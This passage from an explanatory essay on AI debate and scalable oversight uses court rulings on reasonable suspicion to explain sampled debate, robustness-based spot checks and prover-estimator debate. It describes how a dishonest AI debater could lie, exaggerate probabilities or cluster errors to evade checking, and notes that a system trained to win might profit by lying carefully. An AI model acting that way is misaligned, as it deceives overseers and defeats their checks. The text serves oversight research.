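American courts meet this problem when they ask whether the police had enough reason to stop or arrest someone. In *United States v. Arvizu*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002, a border patrol agent had stopped a minivan on a remote unpaved road in Arizona and found 128.85 pounds of marijuana. Before the stop, sensors had shown the van taking a route that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, during the patrols' shift change. The driver had slowed sharply, sat rigid and not looked at the agent. The children in the back had their knees up, as if their feet were on cargo, and they waved on and off for several minutes in a way that looked rehearsed.

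The appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful. As the Justice Department complained in its *Brief for the United States*, the court gave seven of the observations no weight. It discounted slowing down at the sight of a police vehicle, for example, because that is normal. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis". It accepted that each observation could have an innocent explanation, but held that together they justified the stop.

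The appeals court confused whether a fact has an innocent explanation with whether it is evidence of guilt. An observation has an innocent explanation whenever innocent people sometimes behave that way, but it fails to be evidence of guilt only if they behave that way as often as the guilty. If each of the seven facts were 1.5 times as probable for a smuggler as for an innocent driver (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), together they would multiply the odds of smuggling by 17. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, that gives a probability of about 15%, and the standard for a brief stop is well below 50%. The real figure would be lower if the facts overlap. Nervousness alone may explain the slowing, the stiffness and the averted eyes, and plenty of people are nervous around the police.

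Hamer gives an example of a piece of evidence that matters without being sufficient. A wealthy man is murdered, and the accused is one of four beneficiaries under his will. On that evidence alone, the accused is at least three times as likely to be innocent as guilty, but still far more suspect than a stranger.

In *District of Columbia v. Wesby*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2018, the appeals court had made a similar mistake about a party in a vacant house. Police found 21 people there, a makeshift strip club, almost no furniture, and guests who ran or hid. Many said it was a bachelor party, but nobody could name the bachelor. The officers arrested them for unlawful entry, and sixteen of them sued. The trial judge ruled that the officers had lacked probable cause, meaning a substantial chance that the guests knew they weren't allowed in, and the appeals court agreed. It dismissed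 the running and hiding because it was not enough "standing alone", and it dismissed the state of the house for the same reason.

The Supreme Court reversed. The appeals court had sided with the guests mainly because a woman called Peaches said she had invited them. On the phone, Peaches first claimed to be renting the house, then admitted that she had no permission to use it. The Court held that this gave the officers reason to doubt everything else she had told them, including the invitation. As in the fabrication case from the factory example, one exposed lie weakened another statement from the same person, but it did not weaken the evidence of what the officers had seen for themselves.

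In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Wesby's statement that "the whole is often greater than the sum of its parts". At about two in the morning, an officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle. As he pulled up, two people jumped out of a car and ran, and the driver started to reverse with a rear door still open. The local appeals court excluded the call and the flight from its analysis and found that the late hour and the reversing did not justify the stop. The Supreme Court said this analysis left out the most revealing part of the encounter.

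Hamer's formula for dependent evidence explains the slogan about parts and wholes. When an instrument is stuck, its second reading is weaker evidence once we know the first. In R.W., the dependence makes the evidence stronger instead. Reversing out of a parking space might have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 by itself. Once we know that two passengers have just run from the police and left a door open, the ratio might be 5, because an innocent driver would probably stop to ask what was going on. A court that fixes the weight of each fact before looking at the others will get this wrong, and so will a debate judge who rules on one observation without seeing the rest. Under the 2019 rules, the judge can at least use the earlier rounds as context.

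### Can weighing everything together hide weak evidence?

Justice Jackson dissented in R.W., and her objection is hard to dismiss. Any readable opinion, she wrote, has to go through the facts one at a time, give some a lot of weight and others little or none, and then consider them together. She thought that both the local court and the Supreme Court had done this. Every court leaves facts out, such as the make of the car. She accepted that "excise" was a poor choice of word and that the passengers' flight may have deserved some weight. But the local court had a proper reason for ignoring the call, because one officer's unsupported hunch can't give another officer grounds for a stop.

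On this view, the disagreement is only about the likelihood ratio of one fact, the flight. Jackson's general point holds even if the majority was right about the flight. The ratios have to be settled before anyone can multiply them, and arguing over one piece of evidence is a good way to settle its ratio.

Without that step, a judge can build a case from facts that don't support one. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Valdes-Vega* (2013), a majority upheld another stop based on all the circumstances. Judge Pregerson, dissenting, listed them: the driver changed lanes without signalling, drove faster than the traffic on a busy interstate, looked Hispanic, kept his eyes on the road, and had a clean Ford pickup with Mexican plates. He didn't think these added up to suspicion of a crime. A second dissenter objected that the majority had ignored the difference between these innocent acts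 and the ones in *Arvizu*.

If those six facts are as common among innocent drivers as among smugglers, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all six together. But a judge who vaguely feels that each is slightly suspicious, and rates it at 1.5, multiplies the odds by about 11. Small errors in the same direction compound just as real evidence does, and nobody would notice them by looking only at the total.

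Examining evidence piece by piece also reveals a kind of inconsistency that an overall impression can hide. If keeping their eyes on the road makes a driver more likely to be a smuggler, then looking over at the police must make them less likely to be one, because the two likelihood ratios can't both be above 1. An officer who finds both behaviors suspicious is wrong about at least one of them.

Justice Ginsburg raised a related concern in Wesby, although she agreed that the officers could not be sued. Howe (2018) reports in *Opinion analysis* that she feared the Court's decisions tilted the balance "too heavily in favor of police unaccountability", and that she wanted to leave open whether an officer's actual reason for acting should sometimes matter. If it doesn't, lawyers can choose afterwards which suspicious facts to list.

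The courts also get poor feedback on their estimates. Defendants ask a judge to exclude evidence only when a search has found something, so judges in these hearings hear about the minivan full of marijuana and seldom about the innocent families whose children also waved. A court would have to count those families to know how often an innocent driver looks like a smuggler.

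## Can checking a few pieces at random vouch for the whole case?

Suppose Alice asserts all twelve observations about the factory, and the judge picks one at random and checks it thoroughly. Her conclusion fails only if at least six observations are unsound, so if it is wrong, the judge has at least an even chance of picking an unsound one. In a chain of twelve steps, where one false step is enough to break the argument, the chance of picking a false step can be as low as one in twelve.

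Barnes and Christiano relied on this difference in 2020 when they said that a judge could still trust an argument if its conclusion would be wrong only when the argument had many flaws. They did not specify how many. They also weren't hopeful, because they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that robust, or by ones small enough to search. In 2026, Li and colleagues gave a precise measure of how many flaws are enough and built a debate protocol on it.

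### The rules of a sampled debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, on the number of rounds d, and on a limit for how sensitive an argument may be. Alice states her answer to the main question. Each round then goes like this:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and labels each one true or false. When the aggregator is applied to her labels, it must give the answer she is defending. Otherwise she loses at once.
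2. Bob calculates how sensitive that answer is to errors in her labels. If the sensitivity is over the limit, Alice loses.
3. If it is within the limit, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The next round is about that subclaim, and Alice has to defend the label she gave it.

After d rounds the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her label matches the judge's answer.

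In the paper's example, an AI system doing social science research claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The aggregator is a majority vote, so the claim is true if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most half, so the papers she called supportive include mislabelled ones that make up at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, the chance that it is mislabelled is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four.

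If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one mislabelled paper is enough to reverse the vote. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, but the rules let him win by pointing out that the claim is too sensitive. Li and colleagues defend this rule by saying that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and would fail if one judgment changed.

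Bob can object without knowing which labels are wrong, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. In the factoring example, Bob could not find the false interval, but here he can object that Alice's conclusion needs every interval to be free of factors. But the same objection also defeats an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain.

### Hide and seek

The sensitivity measure ρ is easiest to understand as a game of hide and seek. A set of labels is a sensitive block if correcting all of them at once would reverse the aggregator's answer. If Alice is lying, every label in at least one sensitive block must be wrong, and she wants to choose that block at random so that no particular label is likely to be wrong. Bob wants to choose a label to check at random so that he has a good chance of landing in any given sensitive block. If both play optimally, Bob finds a wrong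 label with probability 1/ρ.

Written out, each side's problem is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. In Alice's, each sensitive block B gets a weight u_B of zero or more:

ρ = the largest possible Σ u_B, where for every label i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

In Bob's, each label i gets a weight t_i of zero or more:

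ρ = the smallest possible Σ t_i, where for every sensitive block B, the weights of the labels in B add up to at least 1

The two answers are always equal, by a standard theorem on linear programs. Dividing Bob's weights by their total gives the probabilities he uses in step 3.

If all q subclaims must be true, any single label is a sensitive block. Alice's best plan is to choose one of the q at random to be false, and Bob can only guess which, so ρ = q. In the factory case, where at least seven observations must be sound, Alice's best plan is to choose six of her twelve at random to be false. Each label is then wrong half the time, so ρ = 2. More generally, if she labels k observations sound, k − 6 of them must be false to bring the count below seven, so ρ = k/(k − 6).

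| Observations Alice calls sound | Failures that would reverse the conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a wrong label if she is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 | at least 50% |
| 11 | 5 | 2.2 | at least 45% |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | at least 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | at least 25% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | at least 14% |

Alice might also argue that the factory is innocent. If she says only three observations are sound, her answer is wrong only if at least four of the other nine are sound too. Bob then picks from those nine, and ρ is 9/4.

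The sensitivity limit prevents an honest Alice from winning close cases. With a limit of 3, she can win for "guilty" if at least nine observations are sound and for "innocent" if at most four are. With five to eight sound observations, the probability that the factory did it ranges from 24% to 72%, and she can't win with either answer because the correct labels are too sensitive and any others are false. So if Alice loses because her labels are too sensitive, the judge can infer that the case is close but not that she was wrong.

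ρ is called fractional block sensitivity, a term from query complexity, the study of how much of an input one has to read to know the output. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces Bob's side of the game to a 2008 definition by Aaronson and Alice's side to work by Tal in 2013 and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan in 2016. The word "fractional" distinguishes ρ from two simpler counts, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) presents alongside it. The first is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and the second is the size of the smallest set of pieces that touches every block. When Alice calls eleven observations sound, these counts are 2 and 7, and ρ is 2.2. The second count is the number of observations a judge would have to check to be certain. Random checking requires fewer checks because it only has to give a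 good chance of catching her.

### Strong and weak pieces

Real evidence rarely comes in pieces of equal strength. Write w_i for the weight of piece i, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The margin m is now the smallest total weight that would have to fail before the conclusion changed. There is a simple upper limit on ρ:

ρ ≤ Σ min(1, w_i/m), summed over the pieces that Alice calls sound

Suppose Bob sets t_i = min(1, w_i/m) for the pieces Alice calls sound and zero for the rest. Any sensitive block removes at least m of weight from her case. If a piece she calls sound in the block weighs m or more, its t_i is 1. Otherwise, each piece she calls sound in the block has t_i = w_i/m, and these add up to at least 1. Every sensitive block therefore gets a total of at least 1, as Bob's program requires, so ρ is at most the sum of the t_i. Bob can also work out the t_i by hand, without listing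 the sensitive blocks, of which there are already 2,510 for twelve equal observations.

Suppose a case has eight observations, two with likelihood ratios of 16 and six with ratios of 2. Their weights are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, 4 and 1, for a total of 14. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the odds of guilt are about 164 to 1. The conclusion changes if observations with a total weight of 8 fail, so Bob gives each strong observation a score of 4/8 and each weak one 1/8. The scores add up to 1.75. If he picks one observation to check, with probability proportional to its score, and Alice has mislabeled enough of them to change the conclusion, he has at least a 1/1.75, or 57%, chance of finding a wrong label. If he picked all eight with equal probability, Alice could change the conclusion by lying about only the two strong ones, and he would find a lie 25% of the time.

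Suppose a case combines the eleven weak observations from the last section, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, with the dye in the patients' blood, which has a ratio of 500. The weak observations can't reverse the conclusion even if they all fail, so every sensitive block contains the dye. Bob always disputes the dye, so ρ is 1, the lowest possible value. The formula gives 1.3 because it is only an upper limit. This case is fragile, since one laboratory mix-up would ruin it, but a liar can't hide the decisive error among the weak observations. For ρ to be high, there must be many different places where a few errors could reverse the conclusion.

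### Why Bob catches a liar

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the main question is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. Here ρ is the limit set at the start.

The proof takes one round at a time. Alice's labels lead to the false answer she is defending, while the correct labels would lead to the true one. Correcting the labels she got wrong would therefore reverse the result, so those labels form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ, so he picks a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice starts the next round defending another false answer, and the reasoning repeats. With probability at least 1/ρ^d, she is still defending a falsehood after d rounds and the judge sees it.

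With 99 papers at each level and three rounds, the full argument ends in 970,299 statements. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 300 debates catch it with 99% probability. That is far less work than checking every statement, but the number of debates needed roughly quadruples with each added round. With ten rounds, that minimum chance falls to less than one in a million per debate, the same as Bob's chance of guessing right in a ten-round debate over a chain with four subclaims per step.

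The result also guarantees that an honest Alice always wins, however Bob plays, if the claim has a breakdown that stays under the limit at every level and she can find it and label every subclaim correctly. Both guarantees hold for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol, is reliable on average over many questions.

### Could a cleverer protocol need fewer checks?

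Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. Even a checker that sees the whole argument tree, has an honest Bob's help, and can question Alice freely needs about ρ^d answers from the judge if every step has sensitivity ρ or more. In the three-round example, it needs at least 63 answers to be right 99% of the time.

The argument is the hiding game again, played from Alice's side. However the checker tends to distribute its questions, some sensitive block at the top level gets at most 1/ρ of them. Within each member of that block, another block gets at most 1/ρ of that member's share, and so on to the bottom. The final judgments reached this way together get at most 1/ρ^d of the checker's questions, but changing them would reverse the main answer. With n questions, the checker has at most an n/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about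 none, it can't tell a true case from a false one.

The count assumes that all the final questions are different. If every branch ends in the same question, one answer settles them all, as when twelve observations depend on one patient register. The count also includes questions Bob answers himself by predicting the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but somebody has to write out and search all q^d statements first.

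The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, meaning the only way to learn what the judge thinks about a question is to ask. Some classical results in computer science avoid limits like this one by using the inner workings of each step of a calculation. Doing the same here would require something like the source code of the judge's opinions. Li and colleagues find that implausible but leave open whether a weaker kind of access could help.

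### Spot checks without an opponent

Random checking can also work without Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They instead use a single untrusted system and require the task to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers doesn't change the output.

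In the simplest version of their method, the system runs the whole computation and records every question it would put to the judge, along with the answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it can't change the record later. The system then gives a short proof that the recorded answers lead to the output. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the judge. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, and the chance that all the sampled entries are right is less than 14%. With ε = 5%, the checker needs to ask 40 questions, however long the record is.

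Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation. If the output depends on each of many unpredictable answers, the checker has to look at all of them. This is the same problem as with the chain, but here it arises without a debate.

Their robustness is similar to a low ρ, and Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust computation always has sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because ε counts all answers equally. In the dye example, one wrong answer out of twelve reverses the conclusion, so the case isn't robust even to an error rate of 1 in 12, although Bob would go straight to the dye. Robustness on every input is also a strict requirement. A rule for judging factories would fail it if even one town had exactly seven sound observations. Alice can also break her claim down as the debate goes along, whereas Chen and colleagues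 need a full description of the computation before they start.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make a fragile task robust. This helps against random errors. If each person has a 10% chance of getting a step wrong, all twelve steps in a chain come out right 28% of the time with one person per step and 71% of the time with three independent people. But it doesn't make the chain robust in their sense, because a liar who chooses where to put the errors now needs to corrupt a smaller share of the answers. With three people per step, two wrong answers out of 36 can break the chain, or one in 18, compared with one in 12 before, so ρ rises from 12 to 18. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how redundancy should enter the theory.

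They also show how much a checker gains when the black-box assumption fails. If the judge's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, one question is enough. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a record with one false answer must be wrong almost everywhere, and a checker who picks a random point will almost certainly notice. However, that point usually won't correspond to any actual question. A formula can give a value there, but it is hard to imagine what a person would be answering.

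In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) require robustness only for the input at hand. They also rely on the ability of whoever runs an AI system to restore it to an earlier state. The checker asks for one entry of the record, rewinds the system, and asks for another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that receives only six pixels at a time and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation took a majority vote of the judge's answers on many random sets of six pixels. As the number of votes grew from 256 to about 67 million, the checker's typical number of questions to the judge stayed between 74 and 80.

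This shows that the amount of checking can stay constant, but not that ordinary tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues selected fifty images whose votes were lopsided enough, and they point out that a checker could have estimated a plain majority by sampling about as many votes without questioning any system.

The same point applies to the papers. Even when the judge can assess a paper unaided, Alice is useful because her labels make each check more informative. In a large field, a judge who wants to be wrong only 1% of the time either way needs a random sample of about 180 papers to tell a two-thirds majority from an even split. If Alice has labelled every paper and claims a two-thirds majority when the field is evenly split, 17 random picks from the papers she calls supportive will include a wrong label with 99% probability, and one wrong label is enough to reject her claim. Alice is also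 useful for recursion, which matters when the judge can't assess even one paper without help. But the 17 picks work only if an honest Alice never gets a label wrong.

### What happens to an honest debater who makes mistakes?

Sampled debate does solve one problem from the last section, where Bob could defeat a strong case by showing that a single sample bottle was dirty. Now Alice can label that observation unsound from the start and still claim that the factory is to blame. Her eleven remaining observations give ρ = 2.2, hardly worse than before, and Bob gains nothing by proving that the observation is unsound, because she has already said so.

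That helps Alice only with the faults she knows about. Under the theorem, an honest Alice always wins if every label is correct. If 10% of her labels are honest mistakes, a Bob who can recognise a mistake will ignore the random draw and dispute a wrong label, and she again loses 72% of her debates.

The obvious fix is to replace Bob's choice with a public lottery with the same probabilities. The proof still works because it depends only on them. An honest Alice now loses 10% of the time, when the lottery lands on one of her mistakes, while an Alice who lies about the conclusion loses at least half the time. The judge needs a series of debates to tell the two apart. If the judge distrusts any Alice who loses six or more of twenty cases, an honest one fails about 1% of the time, and one who lies in every case passes about 2% of the time.

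With more rounds, this separation disappears. Suppose each claim splits into twelve subclaims, Alice calls all of them true, and the threshold is seven at every level. After four rounds there are 20,736 final labels. If Alice is honest and gets 10% of them wrong, about 2,074 are false. Because these errors are scattered, the margin at each level keeps her higher labels almost always right, but she still loses about 10% of her debates. If she is lying, she needs only six of the twelve subclaims at the top to be false, six of the twelve under each of those, and so on down. That comes to 6^4, or 1,296, false labels at the bottom, so a label picked at random is false only one time in sixteen.

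So the false case can contain fewer errors than the honest one. Its errors are clustered so that they reverse the answer at each level, but checking a single path to the bottom doesn't reveal the clusters. A system trained to win debates could therefore do better by lying carefully than by being honest and a bit careless.

If the liar is just as careless with her other labels, she loses 15.6% of the time. The judge would need about 750 debates to reliably distinguish that rate from 10%, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a liar will be so careless. She may be able to build her false case around subclaims that are easy to label, whereas an honest debater has to work with whatever evidence exists.

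Alice can reduce the damage by conceding observations she isn't sure of. If she is arguing that the factory is guilty, Bob's weights on the observations she calls unsound are zero, so the lottery never picks them and it doesn't matter if some are sound. Suppose she is 98% sure of nine observations and only 66% sure of the other three, which gives the same overall error rate of 10%. If she claims only the nine, her honest losses fall to 2%, but ρ rises from 2 to 3. The table assumes the same is true at every level.

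| Rounds | Honest losses, claiming twelve | A liar's losses, at least | Honest losses, claiming nine | A liar's losses, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 2% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.3% | 2% | 1.2% |

Conceding the doubtful observations widens the ratio between the liar and the honest debater in the first three rounds, but by the fourth the guarantee is too weak with or without the concessions. The guarantee works at depth d only if the rate of honest mistakes is below 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 2 and ten rounds, fewer than one label in a thousand can be an honest mistake.

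The theorem treats the judge's answer on the last subclaim as the truth, so a judge who is wrong 10% of the time hurts honest Alice as much as her own errors do. In one of the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such arguments, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

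## What changes when debaters give probabilities instead of true-or-false answers?

In a sampled debate, an honest Alice who is 90% sure of an observation has to label it true or false, and she can lose the debate over one wrong label. Saying 90% would be more informative, but then the rules have to reward good probabilities, which is harder than rewarding right answers.

### Why 98% loses to 99.99%

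Barnes and Christiano ran into a problem with probabilities while testing OpenAI's debate rules. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge checks whether the claim is true and favours whoever came closer. The dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate.

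The 2020 rules use a proper scoring rule instead, under which debaters get their best average score by stating the probability they really believe. In the logarithmic version, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be the case. In base 2, the dishonest debater's lead over the honest one is:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
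| Chance | 98% | 2% | |
| Dishonest debater's lead | log₂(0.9999/0.98) = 0.029 | log₂(0.0001/0.02) = −7.64 | −0.12 |

Over a hundred such claims, 98 of them true, the dishonest debater gains 2.8 points and loses 15.3.

These scores also measure how strongly the evidence favours one debater's figures over the other's. Each claim that turns out true favours the dishonest debater's figures by a factor of 1.02, while each claim that turns out false favours the honest debater's by a factor of 200. After 98 true claims and two false ones, the likelihood ratio is about 5,600 in favour of the honest debater's figures.

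The dishonest debater still has a 98% chance of winning any single debate, though. The repair works only if training maximises the average score rather than the number of wins, as Barnes and Christiano specified.

### One of these is false, but which?

Good probabilities for separate claims can still give a bad probability for the conclusion they support. In the factoring example, a dishonest debater might claim that N has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, and so gives each a 50% chance of being true. Multiplying the two as though they were independent gives a 25% chance that N is prime, although the honest debater is certain that it isn't.

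Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of dependent answers. Under their rules, debaters answer each of an opponent's questions assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater now gives the first claim a probability of 50% and the second, assuming the first is true, 0%, so the product is correctly zero.

The problem gets worse with more claims. Suppose exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor. An honest debater who gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty seems to be saying that there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten are empty. The debater can avoid this by giving the probability that each interval is empty if all the earlier ones are. These conditional probabilities start at 90%, fall to 8/9 for the second interval and 7/8 for the third, and reach zero for the tenth.

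A cumulative case has the same problem. Suppose Bob is sure that exactly six of Alice's twelve observations are unsound but has no idea which six. If he gives each a 50% chance of being sound and we treat them as independent, those probabilities imply a 39% chance that at least seven are sound, which Bob knows is impossible. To express what he knows, he needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of sound and unsound observations. He would give 1/924 to each of the 924 combinations with exactly six unsound observations and zero to the rest of the 4,096.

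### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which giving such probabilities is Bob's only job. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised in July 2026, Alice first answers the main question and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round after that goes like this:

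1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims.
3. A random draw from his distribution gives each subclaim an answer, and the aggregator turns these into an answer to the current claim.
4. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between that answer and Bob's earlier probability. She gains if the gap is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction.
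5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob has to stand by the probability he gave it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses an amount based on the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's probability, and Bob's score changes by the opposite amount. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate supplies the evidence for the last subclaim, so the copy can't tailor it to the dispute.

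The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If we number the rounds downward from d to 1, Alice's reward in round k is

ρ^(−k) × a × (M − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim and M is the aggregator's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The opening reward is at most ρ^(−(d+1)), and the judge's answer is worth up to 1.

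Bob no longer has to know where Alice's mistake is. Instead, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

### Two rounds about the factory

Suppose all twelve observations are sound and Alice correctly says that at least seven are, so the factory is probably to blame. The debate has two rounds and ρ is 3. With all rewards multiplied by 27 to avoid fractions, the opening is worth up to 1 point, the first round up to 3, the second up to 9, and the judge's answer up to 27.

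An honest Bob says 100% throughout. Alice gets 1 point for the opening and nothing afterwards, because there is no gap to exploit.

Now suppose Bob lies and says 20%. Alice can expect only 0.2 points from the opening, and she says his figure is too low. She lists her twelve observations. To stay consistent, Bob must assign a 20% probability to at least seven of them being sound. His best option is to say there is an 80% chance that six of them, chosen at random, are unsound. That gives each observation a 60% chance of being sound, so he is off by 40 percentage points on each.

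Alice picks the well near the factory and again says "too low". That observation depends on three subclaims, about the well, the bottle and the instrument. Bob now has to assign a 40% chance to one of them being false. He splits this evenly, giving each subclaim an 87% chance of being true. Alice picks the bottle, the judge confirms that it was clean, and she gets 27 × 0.133, or 3.6 points.

Bob could also have given up the lie earlier:

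| When Bob starts telling the truth | Opening | Round 1 | Round 2 | Judge | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In round 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| In round 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Never | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Bob does best by being honest from the start. If he spreads his error over more subclaims, the error in each one shrinks, from 80 points to 40 to 13, but the stakes grow at least as fast as the error shrinks.

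In a different case, Alice is lying. Six observations are unsound, and neither debater knows which. Bob says 0%, so Alice gets nothing for the opening. He then gives a distribution in which exactly six observations are always unsound. This is consistent with his 0%, because there are never seven sound ones. Alice picks the well, which he has put at 50%, and says "too low". In the next round he says there is a 50% chance that exactly one of its three parts is false, so each part has an 83% chance of being true. If she bets that the bottle was clean, she gains 4.5 points five times out of six and loses 22.5 points the sixth time. Bob therefore keeps her average gain at zero without having to find the flaw.

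But if Alice secretly knew that the bottle was dirty, she could say that 83% is too high and collect 22.5 points while defending a false conclusion. The protocol therefore requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows.

### Stability and its correction

Bob's marginal probability for a subclaim is the probability he gives it by itself, averaged over everything else he says. An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the marginals can grow by at most a factor of ρ on the way to the conclusion. More exactly, for every ε, if all of Bob's marginals are within ε of the truth, then a draw from his distribution must lead the aggregator to the wrong answer with probability at most ρε.

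Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity from the sampled debate, so it is again 2 for twelve sound observations and q for a chain of q true steps. With the twelve observations, if Bob is off by ten points on each, he can be off by at most twenty points on the factory.

The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability differently, requiring the conclusion to hold up only when Bob's *conditional* probabilities were all close to the truth, meaning his probability for each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. This is a much weaker requirement. Suppose all twelve observations are sound. If Bob never gives more than a 10% chance that the next one is unsound, whatever came before, then his probability that six or more are unsound is at most about 0.05%. If only his marginal probabilities have to be within ten points of the truth,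 he can give a 20% chance that six are unsound, about 370 times as much. He does this by assuming that either exactly six are unsound or none are. If the first observation is unsound, he then gives the second a 45% chance of being unsound too, so the June definition doesn't require the conclusion to hold up under his probabilities.

To illustrate the old idea of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving write in the announcement that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Errors would then halve from the subclaims to the main claim. With marginals, any argument that could be wrong fails this requirement. Bob can always claim a 10% chance that all the claims are wrong together, which puts him off by ten points on the main claim too. So ρ is never less than 1, and the revised protocol has to let errors grow and compensate with higher stakes.

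Under the first preprint's formula, the old stakes also grow quickly, by a factor of 80 per round when the allowed error is 10% and the stability is 1/2.

### What the theorems promise

Let V be Alice's total reward, with the judge's answer worth up to 1. The completeness theorem is about an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is ρ-stable at every level. Against any Bob, however powerful, she gets on average

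E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

The proof follows the pattern in the table. If Bob is off by some amount on the current claim, he must either be caught in an inconsistency or be off by at least 1/ρ of that amount on one of the subclaims. Alice picks the subclaim where his error is largest, and the next stake is ρ times larger. Bob always loses more later than he gained from his lie in the opening.

The soundness theorem is about any Alice at all, honest or not. If she answers a share s of the questions correctly, there is a Bob for whom her average over all questions is

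E[V] < s/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is an error that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. In the two-round example, an Alice who always tells the truth can count on 1/27, or 0.037. One who lies about 10% of questions gets at most 0.033 + η, which is less than the truthful Alice gets as long as η is below 0.0037. Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so halving η takes four times as much computation.

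To prove that this Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start him with uniform probabilities. They look for a test Alice could use to tell his probabilities from the truth, adjust them to defeat that test, and repeat. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that it ends after a limited number of steps. But every step needs the right answers, which nobody has, so they stress that the procedure can't be run. The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

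Completeness depends on stability, though soundness doesn't. Suppose a true conclusion rests on a chain of 100 true steps, and the debate has one round, ρ = 2, and stakes of 1, 2 and 4 points. Alice would get 1 point against an honest Bob. A dishonest Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0%, then claim that exactly one step is false. This claim is consistent with his 0% and lets him give each step a 99% probability of being true. When Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she gets 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points instead of 1.

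An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would say the same, because he would also be sure that one step in a hundred was false but have no idea which. The protocol avoids rewarding the obfuscated argument by also giving up on the honest chain.

The honest chain may still work if the designers raise ρ to 100. The stakes become 1, 100 and 10,000, and Bob now loses 100 points for a one-point error. But Alice's guaranteed reward is then only a ten-thousandth of the largest stake. When she lies, Bob's probabilities must be accurate enough to reveal such a small difference, which takes about 100 million times as much computation as an error of 1 would.

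The problem is milder in a close case. If exactly seven of the twelve observations are sound, ρ is 7. With stakes of 1, 2 and 4, Bob can say 0%, be off by only 1/7 on each sound observation, and limit Alice to 0.57 points.

### Do cumulative cases fit?

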